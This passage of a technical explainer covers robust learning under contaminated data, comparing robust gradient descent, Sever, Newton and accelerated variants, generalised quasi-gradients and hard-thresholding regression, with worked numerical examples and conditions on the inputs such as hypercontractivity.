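D_{t+1} ≤ [(b − a + 2α)/(a + b)] D_t + 2β/(a + b).

The factor in front of D_t is below 1 exactly when α < a. In that case, repeating the step brings the bound down to its fixed point, β/(a − α). Projecting onto a convex set that contains w* cannot increase the distance to w*, so the bound still holds.

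For example, take a = 1, b = 3, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The step size is then 0.5, and each step multiplies the bound on the distance by 0.6 and adds 0.05. From a starting distance of 10, the bound falls to 6.05, 3.68 and 2.26 and tends to 0.125. After 14 steps it is within 0.01 of that limit. Prasad and colleagues omit the step size from the last term of their theorem, which would make the limit 0.25, but their proof gives 0.125.

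The limit is the distance at which an adversary could stall the descent. In the flattest direction, the true gradient at distance D has length aD. The adversary may be able to cancel it entirely if the permitted error αD + β is at least as large, which for α < a means D ≤ β/(a − α). If α ≥ a, the error can cancel the gradient at any distance. Prasad and colleagues saw this in simulations, where the algorithm never left its starting point at high enough corruption rates.

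Without convexity, the reduction still holds but the conclusion is weaker. If the error in the gradient estimate is at most β everywhere, a step of size 1/b lowers the risk by at least (‖∇R(w)‖² − β²)/(2b). The risk keeps falling until the norm of the gradient is about β, so w is then an approximate critical point but not necessarily a good model.

In linear regression, α and β have a concrete meaning. Let y = w*·x + z, with independent noise z of variance σ². The per-example gradient at w is

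x(x·(w − w*)) − zx.

For standard Gaussian inputs, the variance of a single example's gradient in any direction is at most 2D² + σ², where D is the distance from w to w*. Far from w*, most of this variance comes from the model's own errors and disappears as the model improves. Suppose the robust mean is off by at most 0.2 standard deviations, about what the variance certificate allows at a corruption rate of 1%. Then α = 0.2√2 ≈ 0.28 and β = 0.2σ. Since a = b = 1 here, the final error is at most 0.2σ/(1 − 0.28), or about 0.28σ, in any dimension and from any starting point. With strongly correlated inputs, a is small and the condition α < a is much harder to meet.

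In logistic regression, the per-example gradient is the input times a number between −1 and 1, so its spread does not grow with D and α can be zero. But the curvature a approaches zero as the parameters w grow, so Prasad and colleagues restrict w to a bounded set.

### Good behaviour at every point visited

The derivation needs the error bound to hold at every w_t. If the clean gradients are widely spread at even one point on the path, the adversary can hide outliers among them and stop the descent or send it far off course. A guarantee for a single fixed w is not enough because w_t depends on the data, and the sample may be unrepresentative at exactly the parameters chosen using it.

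Using a new batch of samples at each step solves this problem, because w_t then depends only on earlier batches and can be treated as fixed when analysing the current one. If each step fails with probability at most δ/T, all T steps succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Splitting the data does leave fewer samples for each step. With a million examples and 14 steps, each batch has about 71,000, which increases a sampling error of order √(d/n) by a factor of √14 ≈ 3.7. This increase is usually acceptable, since the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. Prasad and colleagues regard the splitting as a convenience for the proof, which a more complex argument could probably avoid.

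Splitting the data into batches works under Huber contamination, where the examples are independent. Under strong contamination, splitting doesn't make the batches independent, because the adversary has already seen the whole data set and may have chosen outliers in the first batch to suit the clean examples in the second. The learner then needs newly collected data at each step, or a proof that the gradients behave well at all parameter values at once.

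In linear regression, such a proof can use a single condition on the inputs to control the part of the spread that depends on w. Suppose the average of (v·x)⁴ over the clean examples is at most M for every direction v of length 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average of (v·x)²(x·(w − w*))² by MD² for every w. The University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025) adds that at each w there must be a large subset of examples whose gradients represent the population, but the subset may change from one w to the next.

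### Why not estimate the least-squares formula directly?

For squared loss, the best parameters have a closed formula,

w* = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[xy],

and both expectations are means. The plug-in estimator estimates each of them robustly, once, and puts the results into the formula. It needs no iteration, but its error grows with the size of w*.

Estimating E[xy] directly can give a much larger error than robust gradient descent, even with standard Gaussian inputs, where E[xxᵀ] is the identity matrix and only E[xy] needs estimating. The variance of xy in the direction of w* is 2‖w*‖² + σ², because the label y includes the whole signal w*·x as well as the noise. With 10,000 coefficients all equal to 1, ‖w*‖ is 100. If σ = 1 and the robust mean is again off by at most 0.2 standard deviations, the error can be as large as 28, which is 100 times the limit on the error of robust gradient descent.

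At w = 0 the per-example gradient is −xy, so robust gradient descent reaches the plug-in estimate after one step of size 1 from zero. It then recomputes the gradients at the new parameters, where they are less spread out, and the bound on the error falls from 28 to 8.2, 2.5 and 0.9 as it approaches 0.28. Prasad and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that any robust estimate of the mean of xy must depend on ‖w*‖, so a better mean estimator would not fix the plug-in method.

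Plug-in estimation works well if the spread of the gradients does not depend on w. This holds for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. When fitting one, each example's gradient is a fixed function of w minus a statistic of the example, so one robust mean of that statistic determines the gradient at every w. Prasad and colleagues obtain the same dependence on ε and d with either method.

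### Newton's method and acceleration

Each step of robust gradient descent takes a lot of computation, because the learner must compute a gradient for every example in the batch and then run a robust mean estimator on those gradients. Taking fewer steps would reduce the computation and, if each step uses fresh samples, allow larger batches. Prasad and colleagues left open whether faster optimisation methods would work, since a faster method may also be more sensitive to errors in the gradient.

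Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to account for curvature. The Hessian of the risk is also a mean, so Ioannou, Pydi and Loh (2023), in *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method*, estimate it the same way, treating each example's d × d matrix as a vector of d² numbers. Once the parameters are close enough to w*, the part of the error bound that depends on the starting point shrinks in proportion to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536 over four steps. The number of steps near the optimum grows like log log(1/ε), compared with log(1/ε) for robust gradient descent. For least squares, one exact Newton step reaches w*, and the plug-in estimator is the robust version of that step taken from zero. Repeating the robust step removes the dependence on ‖w*‖.

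In high dimensions, the faster convergence requires much more computation. The mean estimator takes time of order d³ on vectors of length d, and so d⁶ on flattened Hessians. At d = 100, that is a million times as much work per step, ignoring constants. The error bound also grows from order √(ε log d) to d√(ε log d), unless the coordinates of the input satisfy an independence condition. To reduce the computation, Ioannou and colleagues propose estimating only the product of the Hessian with a vector v, by taking the difference between robust gradients at w + hv and w and dividing by h. Reducing h makes this approximation more accurate but magnifies the errors in the gradients. The best choice of h leaves an error of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at a corruption rate of 1%, compared with 0.1 for √ε. They offer this as a conjecture, because nobody has worked out how such errors accumulate in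 the method's linear solver.

Acceleration uses only gradients. Nesterov's method, the standard version, adds part of the previous move to each new one. With exact gradients, it reduces the number of steps from order κ to order √κ, where κ is the condition number. Marchis and Loh combined it with the geometric median estimator for heavy-tailed regression and found only a constant-factor gain. Their theorem requires κ below 1.76, where plain gradient descent is already fast. At κ = 1.5, plain gradient descent with exact gradients multiplies the distance to the minimizer by 0.2 per step, while the accelerated bound multiplies it by 0.43. The accelerated bound is better only when α is between about 0.29a and 0.37a, beyond which the theorem no longer applies.

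They report larger gains for the Frank–Wolfe method, which moves at each step towards the permitted point that minimises a linear approximation of the loss. Acceleration improves its error in well-conditioned heavy-tailed regression from order n^(−1/6) to n^(−1/5), but plain robust gradient descent achieves n^(−1/2) on the same problem.

Acceleration helps more on badly conditioned problems. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) studies such problems in distributed training, where many computers send gradients to a server and some of them may send anything. It bounds the squared error of the combined gradient by ζ² + r‖∇R(w)‖², a constant plus a term proportional to the squared gradient norm. Three 2025 analyses that the paper compares with its own each allow only one of these terms. The paper's accelerated method handles both and reaches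 the same order of final error as plain gradient descent, but it needs r below order 1/√κ, where κ is the condition number, while plain descent converges for r up to about 1. Earlier accelerated methods that allowed the proportional term mostly needed r to be 1/κ or less. In the worst case, acceleration lowers the tolerable share of bad computers from order 1/κ to 1/κ^1.5. At κ = 100, ignoring constants, it cuts the number of steps by a factor of 10 and lowers the tolerable share from 1% to 0.1%.

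## How can an ordinary learner be made robust without rewriting it?

Robust gradient descent changes every step of training, so using it means giving up existing training software, including solvers that compute a least-squares fit directly. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method of the same name that keeps the training procedure unchanged. It trains a model in the usual way, looks for outliers among the per-example gradients at the finished model, deletes some examples and trains again.

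### Train, score, delete, retrain

The learner can be any procedure that finds an approximate critical point of the average training loss, which most training methods do. Sever puts a loop around it:

1. Train on the current data to get parameters w.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at w, and subtract the average gradient from each.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred gradients as its rows.
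4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient along v.
5. If the average score is at most a fixed multiple of σ², where σ² bounds the variance of the clean gradients, stop and return w. Otherwise draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, delete every example that scores at or above it, and go back to step 1.

Steps 2 to 5 apply one round of the randomised filter to gradients instead of data points, with a single random threshold for all examples. Apart from the training itself, the main computation is finding one singular vector.

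The filter printed in the paper compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ. The units don't match, because each score is a squared gradient. The sum also grows with the number of examples, so the rule, taken literally, would keep deleting examples from a large, clean data set. The proof uses the average score, and its arithmetic works with a threshold of 12σ².

In the example of 99 clean points and one outlier, the gradients at the least-squares slope of −0.98 were about −1.98 for each clean point and +196 for the outlier. They sum to zero, as at any least-squares fit. The scores are therefore 3.92 for each clean point and about 38,440 for the outlier, with an average of 388. The random threshold always deletes the outlier and has a 1 in 9,801 chance of also deleting the clean points. Retraining on the 99 clean points gives a slope of 1, where every gradient is zero, and Sever stops.

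Deleting the worst-fitting point failed on the same data, but the extreme input that kept the outlier's residual small also makes its gradient large.

This large gradient is no accident of the example. Suppose the average gradient at the trained model is exactly zero, a fraction ε of the examples are outliers, and the clean examples have average gradient g. To cancel g, the outliers must have an average gradient of

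−g(1 − ε)/ε,

which at a corruption rate of 1% is 99 times as long as g. By the two-group formula behind the variance certificate, the variance of all the gradients along g is then at least (1 − ε)‖g‖²/ε. In the example this is 99 × 1.98² = 388, the average score. A model that is far from a critical point of the clean loss therefore comes with a large variance, which the filter can detect. If the largest variance is only λ, the clean gradient cannot be longer than √(λε/(1 − ε)).

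One round of deletion may not be enough. A support vector machine gives zero gradient to any example it classifies correctly with margin at least one, so some outliers can go undetected when others shift the boundary enough for them to meet this condition. The hidden outliers become detectable only after the learner deletes the others and retrains, as happened in the paper's spam-filter experiments. In those experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler rule that doesn't require knowing σ. They ran a fixed number of rounds and deleted a fixed share of the examples in each, choosing those with the highest scores.

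### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns approximate critical points. A parameter setting is a γ-approximate critical point if no permitted move lowers the risk at a rate greater than γ per unit of distance. When every direction is permitted, this means the gradient has length at most γ.

The theorem assumes that at least (1 − ε)n of the n training examples form a good subset G. The learner does not know which examples belong to G, but two conditions must hold at every permitted w:

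- The per-example gradients in G have variance at most σ² in every direction.
- The average gradient over G is within σ√ε of the true gradient ∇R(w).

If the learner always finds a γ-approximate critical point of its training loss, then with probability at least 9/10 Sever returns an approximate critical point of the population risk, with accuracy

γ + O(σ√ε).

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, although it affects how many examples the two conditions require. The loss need not be convex.

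The proof reuses the filter's analysis, with gradients in place of data points, and adds one step at the end. Whenever the average score exceeds 12σ², the outliers account for at least half of the total score, so each round deletes on average at least as many outliers as members of G. The number of deleted good examples plus surviving outliers therefore does not rise on average. It starts at no more than εn, so the probability that it ever exceeds 10εn is at most 1/10. The argument works only if at least two thirds of the data survive, so with these constants it covers corruption rates up to about 3%.

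When the filter stops, the average gradient over the surviving data is nearly zero, because the learner has just been trained on them. The filter guarantees that the surviving outliers have shifted this average by at most order σ√ε. Deleting members of G can shift it by the same order, because G's gradients have bounded variance, and the second condition allows a further difference of σ√ε between G's average gradient and the population's. So the true gradient is also close to zero. At a corruption rate of 1%, the three terms add up to at most about 0.8σ. Sever therefore doesn't need a robust estimate of the gradient at any other w, including those the learner passed through during training.

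### From a small gradient to a low risk

A small gradient is weak evidence that a model is good unless the risk has a helpful shape, such as convexity. Suppose the risk is convex, and let w be Sever's output, w* the best permitted parameters, and δ the accuracy from the theorem. Along the straight line from w to w*, the risk starts with a slope of at least −δ, and by convexity the slope never decreases. The risk therefore falls by at most δ times the distance from w to w*. If all permitted parameters lie within a radius r of the origin, the excess risk is at most of order r(σ√ε + γ).

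Strong convexity gives a better bound. If the risk has curvature at least a in every direction, the slope along the line from w to w* rises by at least a per unit of distance, and it cannot be positive at w*. The distance D between the two points therefore satisfies −δ + aD ≤ 0, so D is at most δ/a and the excess risk is at most δ²/(2a). Diakonikolas and colleagues state somewhat looser constants but the same order, (σ²ε + γ²)/a. For a fixed curvature, halving the corruption rate halves the part of this bound due to corruption. Without strong convexity, that part falls only by a factor of √2.

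For squared loss, the clean gradients spread out more as w moves away from w*, so a single σ for the whole permitted set may be very large. Running Sever repeatedly can address this. The first run confines w* to a ball around its output, and the next run searches only that ball, where the gradients are less spread out. If the spread is at most σ₀ + σ₁D at distance D from w*, and a is at least a large enough multiple of σ₁√ε, each run at least halves the radius until it is of order (σ₀√ε + γ)/a. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the starting radius. The requirement on a plays the same role as the condition α < a for robust gradient descent.

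### One good subset or many

Robust gradient descent can rely on a different good subset at each w, but Sever needs the same subset G throughout because its deletions are permanent. If G changed after each retraining, the counts of missing good examples and remaining outliers could not be carried over from one round to the next.

Suppose a different 0.5% of the clean examples have extreme gradients at each of 200 parameter settings, and every clean example has an extreme gradient at one of them. At each setting, robust gradient descent can treat that 0.5% as additional outliers. No clean example is well behaved at all 200 settings, so Sever's theorem does not apply.

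Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, examine what the shared subset costs in samples. Sever's general sample bound assumes that no clean example's gradient ever differs from the average gradient by more than some length L. Gao and colleagues found an error in that bound and corrected it to order

dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. If the gradients have variance σ² in each of d directions, L must be at least σ√d, and the bound becomes at least d²/ε + d³. With 100 parameters and a corruption rate of 1%, that is two million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the clean gradients are unbounded, as they are for Gaussian data under squared loss, L is infinite and the bound says nothing.

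Gao and colleagues estimate the gradient robustly at each step and reach the same order of error due to corruption with about d/ε examples, or 10,000 in this case. They lay an imaginary fine grid over the permitted parameters and estimate the gradient at the grid point nearest to the current w. The gradients of the clean data then have to be well behaved only at the grid points, and because the population risk is smooth, rounding w to the grid adds little error. They also prove that no method can do better on convex problems of this kind, up to logarithmic factors.

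A single subset of the data can sometimes serve every w without requiring many more examples. In logistic regression and support vector machines, each gradient is the input multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so if a subset's inputs have bounded variance, its gradients do too at every w. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for such models from d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor. According to the University of Washington notes, the statistical advantage of robust gradient descent amounts to logarithmic factors in some settings and is hardly noticeable in practice.

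Sever also requires the learner to find an approximate critical point of a loss that includes the outliers, and the adversary can make that loss much harder to minimise than the clean one. For least squares, a direct formula avoids this problem. In general, as Gao and colleagues point out, the known fast methods for finding approximate critical points need a smooth objective. The population risk may be smooth even when the individual losses are not, because averaging smooths out their kinks, but outliers and deletions can undo this effect.

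### How much work each method takes

Robust gradient descent filters at every step, so each step goes through the whole data set. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train on large data sets, uses only one or a few examples per step, so its time per step does not depend on the size of the data set. With a million examples, computing a robust estimate at each step removes most of that advantage. Robust gradient descent also restarts its filtering at each step, so it may have to find the same outliers repeatedly. Sever deletes points permanently and scores the data once per retraining. If three or four retrainings are enough, it takes a few times as long as ordinary training, plus the time for scoring.

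This advantage is largely practical. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that the two methods have similar theoretical running-time guarantees when built from the same components, and later work has made robust gradient descent much faster. *Robust Regression Revisited* (Jambulapati, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines acceleration with faster mean estimation to solve smooth regression problems in time of order nd√κ, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the condition number. This is about as long as ordinary accelerated gradient descent takes on the full data set. The guarantee requires εκ² to be below a constant, so a condition number of 10 limits the corruption rate ε to around 1%, ignoring constants. Stochastic methods can still train much faster than this, and Sever can use them without modification.

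The number of retrainings Sever needs in the worst case is less clear. Each round except the last deletes at least one example, so Sever needs no more than n. The University of Washington notes give a bound of order d after some preprocessing, which still allows thousands of retrainings for a model with 10,000 parameters. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that a constant number was often enough in practice, but an adversary may be able to force more, as with the filter itself. Each retraining changes all the gradients, so the learner cannot reuse the scores from one round in the next. The notes describe it as an open question whether a number of retrainings polynomial in the logarithm of the problem size is always enough.

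Jambulapati and colleagues give a partial answer for linear regression. Their variant of Sever needs about 1/ε calls to an ordinary least-squares solver, up to logarithmic factors, when the inputs and the noise are both hypercontractive and εκ is below a constant. At a corruption rate of 1%, that is on the order of a hundred calls, and the number of inputs has almost no effect on this count. However, the method needs a sample size of order d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴, again up to logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs and 1% corruption, that is about 20 billion examples, ignoring constants, so the result is more useful for showing what is possible in principle than for fitting a particular data set.

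### Why filtering does not get stuck

The filter reduces the weights of data points until the weighted data look well behaved. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, treat this as an optimisation problem. The learner chooses weights q for the data points, each at most 1/((1 − ε)n), to minimise F(q), a measure of how badly behaved the weighted data are. For mean estimation, F is the largest variance of the weighted data in any direction. The problem is not convex, because moving weight gradually from one tight cluster to another raises the variance on the way. A descent method could therefore stop at a poor local minimum, so it isn't obvious that the filter should succeed.

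When estimating a mean with a corruption rate ε below one third, at every stationary point the largest variance is at most ((1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε))² times the smallest achievable value. This factor is 1.04 at a corruption rate of 1% and 1.65 at 10%.

The guarantee fails when one third of the data is corrupted. Take three points on a line, each with a third of the data, where the first two are close together and the third, an outlier, is far away. If the weight is split equally between the second and third points, the first point is slightly further from the weighted mean than either of them. Moving weight to the first point would raise the variance, so the learner keeps these weights, however far away the outlier is. The filter avoids this by starting from equal weights on all the data and choosing its step sizes carefully. Zhu and colleagues prove that it works at any corruption rate below one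 half, whereas the simpler proof described earlier only covers rates up to about 13%.

Regression is harder. To bound the prediction error, the learner wants weights under which the inputs are hypercontractive and the noise is well behaved in every direction. The corresponding optimisation problem can have arbitrarily bad stationary points even when the corruption rate is close to zero, so following the ordinary gradient of F is not safe. Zhu and colleagues replace it with a score g(x, y; q) for each data point, chosen so that, for some constant C,

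E_q[g] ≤ E_G[g] implies F(q) ≤ C · F(G),

where E_q is the average under the learner's weights and E_G is the average over the clean points. They call such a score a generalised quasi-gradient. It need not point downhill at every q. It only has to ensure that weights with a low average score are good weights.

The learner cannot check the left-hand side, because that requires knowing which points are clean. But it can use a low-regret algorithm to lower the weights of high-scoring points, recompute the scores and repeat. Over many rounds, the algorithm's average score is about as low as it would have been under any fixed choice of weights, including equal weights on the clean points. So in at least one round, the learner's average score is at most slightly above the clean points' average. F is small in that round, by a slightly stronger version of the implication that allows for this gap.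 The learner can compute F and stop once it is small. The filter is an algorithm of this kind, and its usual score for mean estimation, the squared distance from the mean along the direction of largest variance, is a quasi-gradient.

For regression, Zhu and colleagues use two scores in turn. The first is (v·x)⁴, with v the direction in which the fourth moment is largest relative to the squared variance. This reduces the weight of points with dangerous inputs. The second is

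(y − w·x)²(v·x)²,

where w is the least-squares fit under the current weights. With the squared loss halved, this is the square of the example's gradient along v, so it has the same form as Sever's score. The difference is in the choice of v. Sever takes the direction in which the average score is largest, while Zhu and colleagues take the one in which it is largest relative to the average of (v·x)². Sever's choice therefore depends on the units of the inputs. Recording one input in millimetres instead of metres multiplies that component of every gradient by 1,000, and Sever will tend to look there first. The relative measure does not change.

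The resulting bound on excess prediction error is of order ε, which improves on an earlier bound of order √ε. Sever's bound for strongly convex risks is also of order ε, but it grows as the curvature a shrinks, whereas the new bound does not depend on how strongly the inputs are correlated. However, the new method requires stronger assumptions about the data and more computation. Finding the worst direction for a fourth moment is hard in general, so Zhu and colleagues assume that the clean inputs satisfy the fourth-moment bound in a form that an algorithm can verify by writing it as a sum of squares. The constants in the proof also limit it to corruption rates of up to about 0.1% for Gaussian inputs.

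## What does linear regression require of the data?

Robust gradient descent and Sever both assume the clean gradients have bounded variance. In least-squares regression, that variance depends on the fourth moments of the inputs, so bounded input variance isn't enough. Correlation between the inputs also lowers the corruption rate these methods can tolerate.

### The variance of the gradients

Let y = w*·x + z, where the inputs x have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the noise z has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x. Write u = w − w* for the error in the parameters and D for its length. As before, the gradient of the halved squared loss on one example is

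g = x(x·u) − zx.

Its mean is Σu, because the noise averages out. The covariance matrix is the mean of ggᵀ minus Σu(Σu)ᵀ. Multiplying out ggᵀ gives (x·u)²xxᵀ, z²xxᵀ and a cross term that contains z only once. The cross term averages to zero, and independence turns the mean of z²xxᵀ into σ²Σ. Diakonikolas and colleagues derive the same formula with an extra factor of four, because they do not halve the loss:

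Cov(g) = E[(x·u)²xxᵀ] + σ²Σ − Σuuᵀ Σ.

The leading term multiplies four input values together, so it is a fourth moment, and it grows with D². For a single input with variance 1 and fourth moment M, the formula becomes

Var(g) = (M − 1)D² + σ².

If x is always 1 or −1, then M = 1 and the variance of the clean gradients doesn't depend on the distance from w*. A Gaussian input has M = 3, which gives the earlier variance of 2D² + σ². A heavy-tailed input can have variance 1 and a fourth moment M of a million. The clean gradients then have a mean of D and a standard deviation of at least about 1,000D, so an adversary can easily hide outliers among them.

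Hypercontractivity excludes such inputs. It requires a constant C such that, for every direction v,

E[(v·x)⁴] ≤ C (E[(v·x)²])².

Both sides change by the same factor if someone records an input in different units, so the condition concerns the shape of the distribution and not its scale. For Gaussian inputs C is 3, however many there are and however strongly they are correlated. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance of the gradient along a direction v of length 1 is then at most

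(C·E[(x·u)²] + σ²) · E[(v·x)²].

If the largest variance of the inputs in any direction is 1, this is at most CD² + σ².

### An input that is almost always zero

Every algorithm needs some condition of this kind. Suppose one input is 1/√ε or −1/√ε, with probability ε/2 each, and zero otherwise. Its variance is ε × 1/ε = 1, and its fourth moment is ε × 1/ε² = 1/ε. If the corruption rate ε is 1%, the input is 10 or −10 in about one example in a hundred and zero in the rest.

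An adversary can replace those rare examples with ones in which the input is zero. A sample may contain slightly more than εn of them, but if the input is non-zero slightly less often, the adversary can nearly always replace them all. The remaining data contain no information about this input's coefficient. This is the deletion of a dimension described earlier, with the input scaled so that its variance does not reveal the problem. If the true coefficient is b and the learner guesses zero, the expected squared error of its predictions on clean data rises by b².

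The gradient formula leads to the same conclusion. Without noise, the gradient is zero on 99% of the examples and 100 times the error on the rest, so its mean has size D and its standard deviation is √99 D. Deleting 1% of the data can move a mean by up to √(1/99) standard deviations, which here equals D. The adversary can therefore reduce the mean gradient to zero, however far w is from w*.

Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, note that any method needs to assume more than a bounded covariance. A bounded covariance can be insufficient even without an adversary, because inputs with an identity covariance matrix can be non-zero so rarely that a typical sample contains only zeros, as Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020) point out in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*.

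Hypercontractivity prevents this by limiting how much of the variance a small group of examples can contribute. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, any fraction ε of the clean distribution contributes at most √(Cε) of the variance in any direction. For Gaussian inputs and ε = 1%, this bound is 17%, and the true maximum is about 8.5%. For the rare input, C is 1/ε and the bound is 100%. To guarantee that at least half of the variance remains after any fraction ε is deleted, Cε must be at most 1/4, so C can be as large as 25 when the corruption rate is 1%.

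### Sever's guarantee for regression

Diakonikolas and colleagues apply Sever to least squares under three conditions. They are easiest to state with the inputs scaled so that their variance is at most 1 in every direction:

- The noise is independent of the inputs and has mean zero and variance at most σ².
- The fourth moment E[(v·x)⁴] is at most C for every direction v of length 1.
- The inputs have variance at least a in every direction, where a is at least a constant multiple of √(Cε).

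Given a number of examples of order d⁵/ε² under strong contamination, running Sever repeatedly on a shrinking ball returns, with probability at least 9/10, parameters whose distance from w* is of order

(σ√ε + ε)/a.

For fixed σ and a, this is of order √ε and does not depend on the number of inputs. The short statement of the theorem in the body of the paper omits the lower bound a, but it cannot hold without one, because an input that hardly varies provides almost no information about its coefficient. If there is no lower bound but w* has length at most r, the theorem still limits the excess risk to order √ε((σ + √ε)r + √C r²).

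The sample requirement comes from the step of the proof that bounds the fourth moments of the inputs in Sever's good subset. The bound must hold in all directions at once because the same subset must work for every w. Diakonikolas and colleagues first set aside inputs longer than about 2√d/ε^(1/4), so (v·x)⁴ is at most about 16d²/ε in every direction v. To keep the error in the fourth moment below a constant, the tail probabilities in the sample must all be within about ε/d² of their true values. With n samples, the error in these probabilities is about √(d/n), and setting this equal to ε/d² gives n = d⁵/ε².

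With 100 inputs and a corruption rate of 1%, this comes to 10¹⁴ examples, ignoring constants. For Gaussian inputs, Adil and colleagues list two later, fast algorithms that need only order d/ε examples, or 10,000 in this case. Both have the same restriction on correlated inputs as Sever's theorem.

### How correlated inputs limit the corruption rate

Keep the largest variance of the inputs at 1, so that the smallest is 1/κ, where κ is the condition number. At distance D from w*, the clean gradients can have a standard deviation of order D, even without noise. A robust mean estimator then makes an error of order √ε D. The true gradient is Σu, and if u points in the direction of smallest variance, its length is only D/κ. The estimate is useful only if its error is smaller than the gradient, which requires

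√ε D < D/κ, or √ε·κ < 1.

The corruption rate must therefore be below about 1/κ². This is the condition α < a for robust gradient descent to converge, expressed in terms of the inputs. Sever's theorem has the same limit, because its lower bound on the variance requires 1/κ to be at least a constant multiple of √(Cε).

A condition number κ of 10 is common in real data. Two inputs of equal variance reach it when their correlation is 0.82. The corruption rate must then be below 1%, ignoring constants. With the constants used earlier for Gaussian inputs, where the robust mean is off by at most 2√ε standard deviations, the condition becomes 2√(2ε) < 0.1, and the limit drops to about 0.12%, or one example in 800. Even at 0.1%, just below this limit, the bound on the distance from w* is about 6σ, compared with 0.28σ for uncorrelated inputs at a corruption rate of 1%. A correlation of 0.98 raises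 κ to 99 and lowers the limit to about 0.01%, again ignoring constants.

This derivation is pessimistic because it combines the largest possible spread with the smallest possible gradient. If the error u lies entirely in the direction of smallest variance, then x·u has variance D²/κ instead of D², and the gradients have a standard deviation of order D/√κ. The condition then becomes √ε/√κ < 1/κ, or ε < 1/κ. At κ = 10, this allows 10% corruption, ignoring constants. According to Adil and colleagues, Jambulapati and colleagues obtained this weaker condition by measuring the error in the predictions instead of the parameters.

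If the covariance matrix were known, the learner could rescale the inputs so that κ = 1, and the limit would disappear. Estimating that matrix is difficult in high dimensions when the inputs are corrupted. It is much easier when the adversary can change only the labels, because the inputs are then clean.

### Leverage

In a least-squares fit, the leverage of an example is the amount by which the fitted value at that example moves when its label moves by 1. It depends only on the inputs:

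hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹xᵢ.

Leverage is always between 0 and 1. With one input and no intercept, an example's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of x² over all examples. In the earlier data set of 99 clean points and one outlier at x = 100, the outlier has a leverage of 0.990 and each clean point 0.0001.

An example's residual equals (1 − hᵢ) times the gap between its label and the prediction of a line fitted to all the other examples. The line fitted to the 99 clean points predicts 100 at the outlier's input, and the outlier's label is −100, so the gap is 200. Multiplying by 1 − hᵢ = 0.0098 gives the residual of 1.96 that made the outlier look better than the clean points.

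High leverage is not harmful in itself. A clean point at x = 100, y = 100 would lie on the true line and make the fit more accurate. If the labels had noise of standard deviation 1, adding this point to the 99 ordinary ones would reduce the standard error of the slope from 0.10 to 0.01.

### Huber's loss

The classical remedy for bad labels is to penalise large residuals less than squared loss does. Huber's loss for a residual r is r²/2 when |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − c²/2 otherwise. Its derivative is r in the first case and c or −c, matching the sign of r, in the second. The gradient from an example with feature vector x therefore has length at most c‖x‖, whatever the label.

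In the earlier label attack, the hundredth point sits at x = 1 with the label −100, and least squares gives a slope of −0.01. With c = 1, the outlier contributes exactly 1 to the total gradient, and the clean points balance this at a slope of 1 − 1/99, or about 0.99. Changing the outlier's label from −100 to −1,000,000 doesn't change this slope.

Huber's loss limits the effect of the residual, but the gradient still multiplies that effect by the input, so an outlier at x = 100, y = −100 can contribute up to 100 to the gradient. The 99 clean points together can contribute at most 99, so they cannot balance the outlier until the slope is close enough to −1 that the outlier's residual falls below 1. The minimum is at a slope of −0.990, which is slightly worse than the −0.980 that least squares gave.

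Least absolute deviation regression, which minimises the sum of |r|, has the same weakness and returns a slope of exactly −1. Pensia and colleagues cite the general result that one example with a corrupted input and label can have an unbounded effect on convex estimators of this kind.

### Hard thresholding

Another approach is to discard the examples that fit worst. Legendre suggested this when he published the method of least squares in 1805. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, prove that a version called TORRENT works against an adversary who sees all the data and then changes a fraction of the labels. The learner chooses a fraction β at least as large as the corruption rate, starts with all n examples in the active set, and repeats three steps:

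1. Fit least squares to the active set.
2. Compute the residual of every example, including those outside the active set.
3. Make the (1 − β)n examples with the smallest residuals the new active set.

Examples that drop out can return later, unlike in Sever. To see why the method works, suppose there is no noise and write bᵢ for the amount by which the adversary changed label i. The fit on an active set S is

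w = w* + (Σ_S xxᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_S bᵢxᵢ,

so only corrupted labels inside S cause an error. A corrupted example enters the next active set only by displacing a clean one with a residual at least as large. The clean residuals are x·(w* − w), which are small if w is close to w*. Any corruption that survives the cut must then be small too, and the next fit is closer still.

Let Λ be the largest sum of (v·x)² over any βn examples and any unit vector v, and let λ be the smallest such sum over any (1 − β)n examples. Bhatia and colleagues show that each round multiplies the overall size of the surviving corruption by at most (1 + √2)Λ/λ. If this factor is below 1, the fit converges to w* exactly. Like hypercontractivity, this condition limits how much of the spread any small group of examples can account for. With unlimited Gaussian data and β = 1%, the largest 1% of inputs in any direction account for 8.5%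 of the spread, so the factor is about 2.41 × 0.085/0.915, or 0.22.

The proof covers finite Gaussian samples with corruption rates below 1/65, or about 1.5%, and requires on the order of d examples. The condition number does not matter, because rescaling the inputs leaves the predictions of a least-squares fit unchanged. In simulations with 50,000 inputs and 40% of the labels corrupted, a faster variant had lower error than the best available solver for a competing convex method and ran 20 times faster. But those corruptions were random, so they were easier to detect than ones an adversary would choose.

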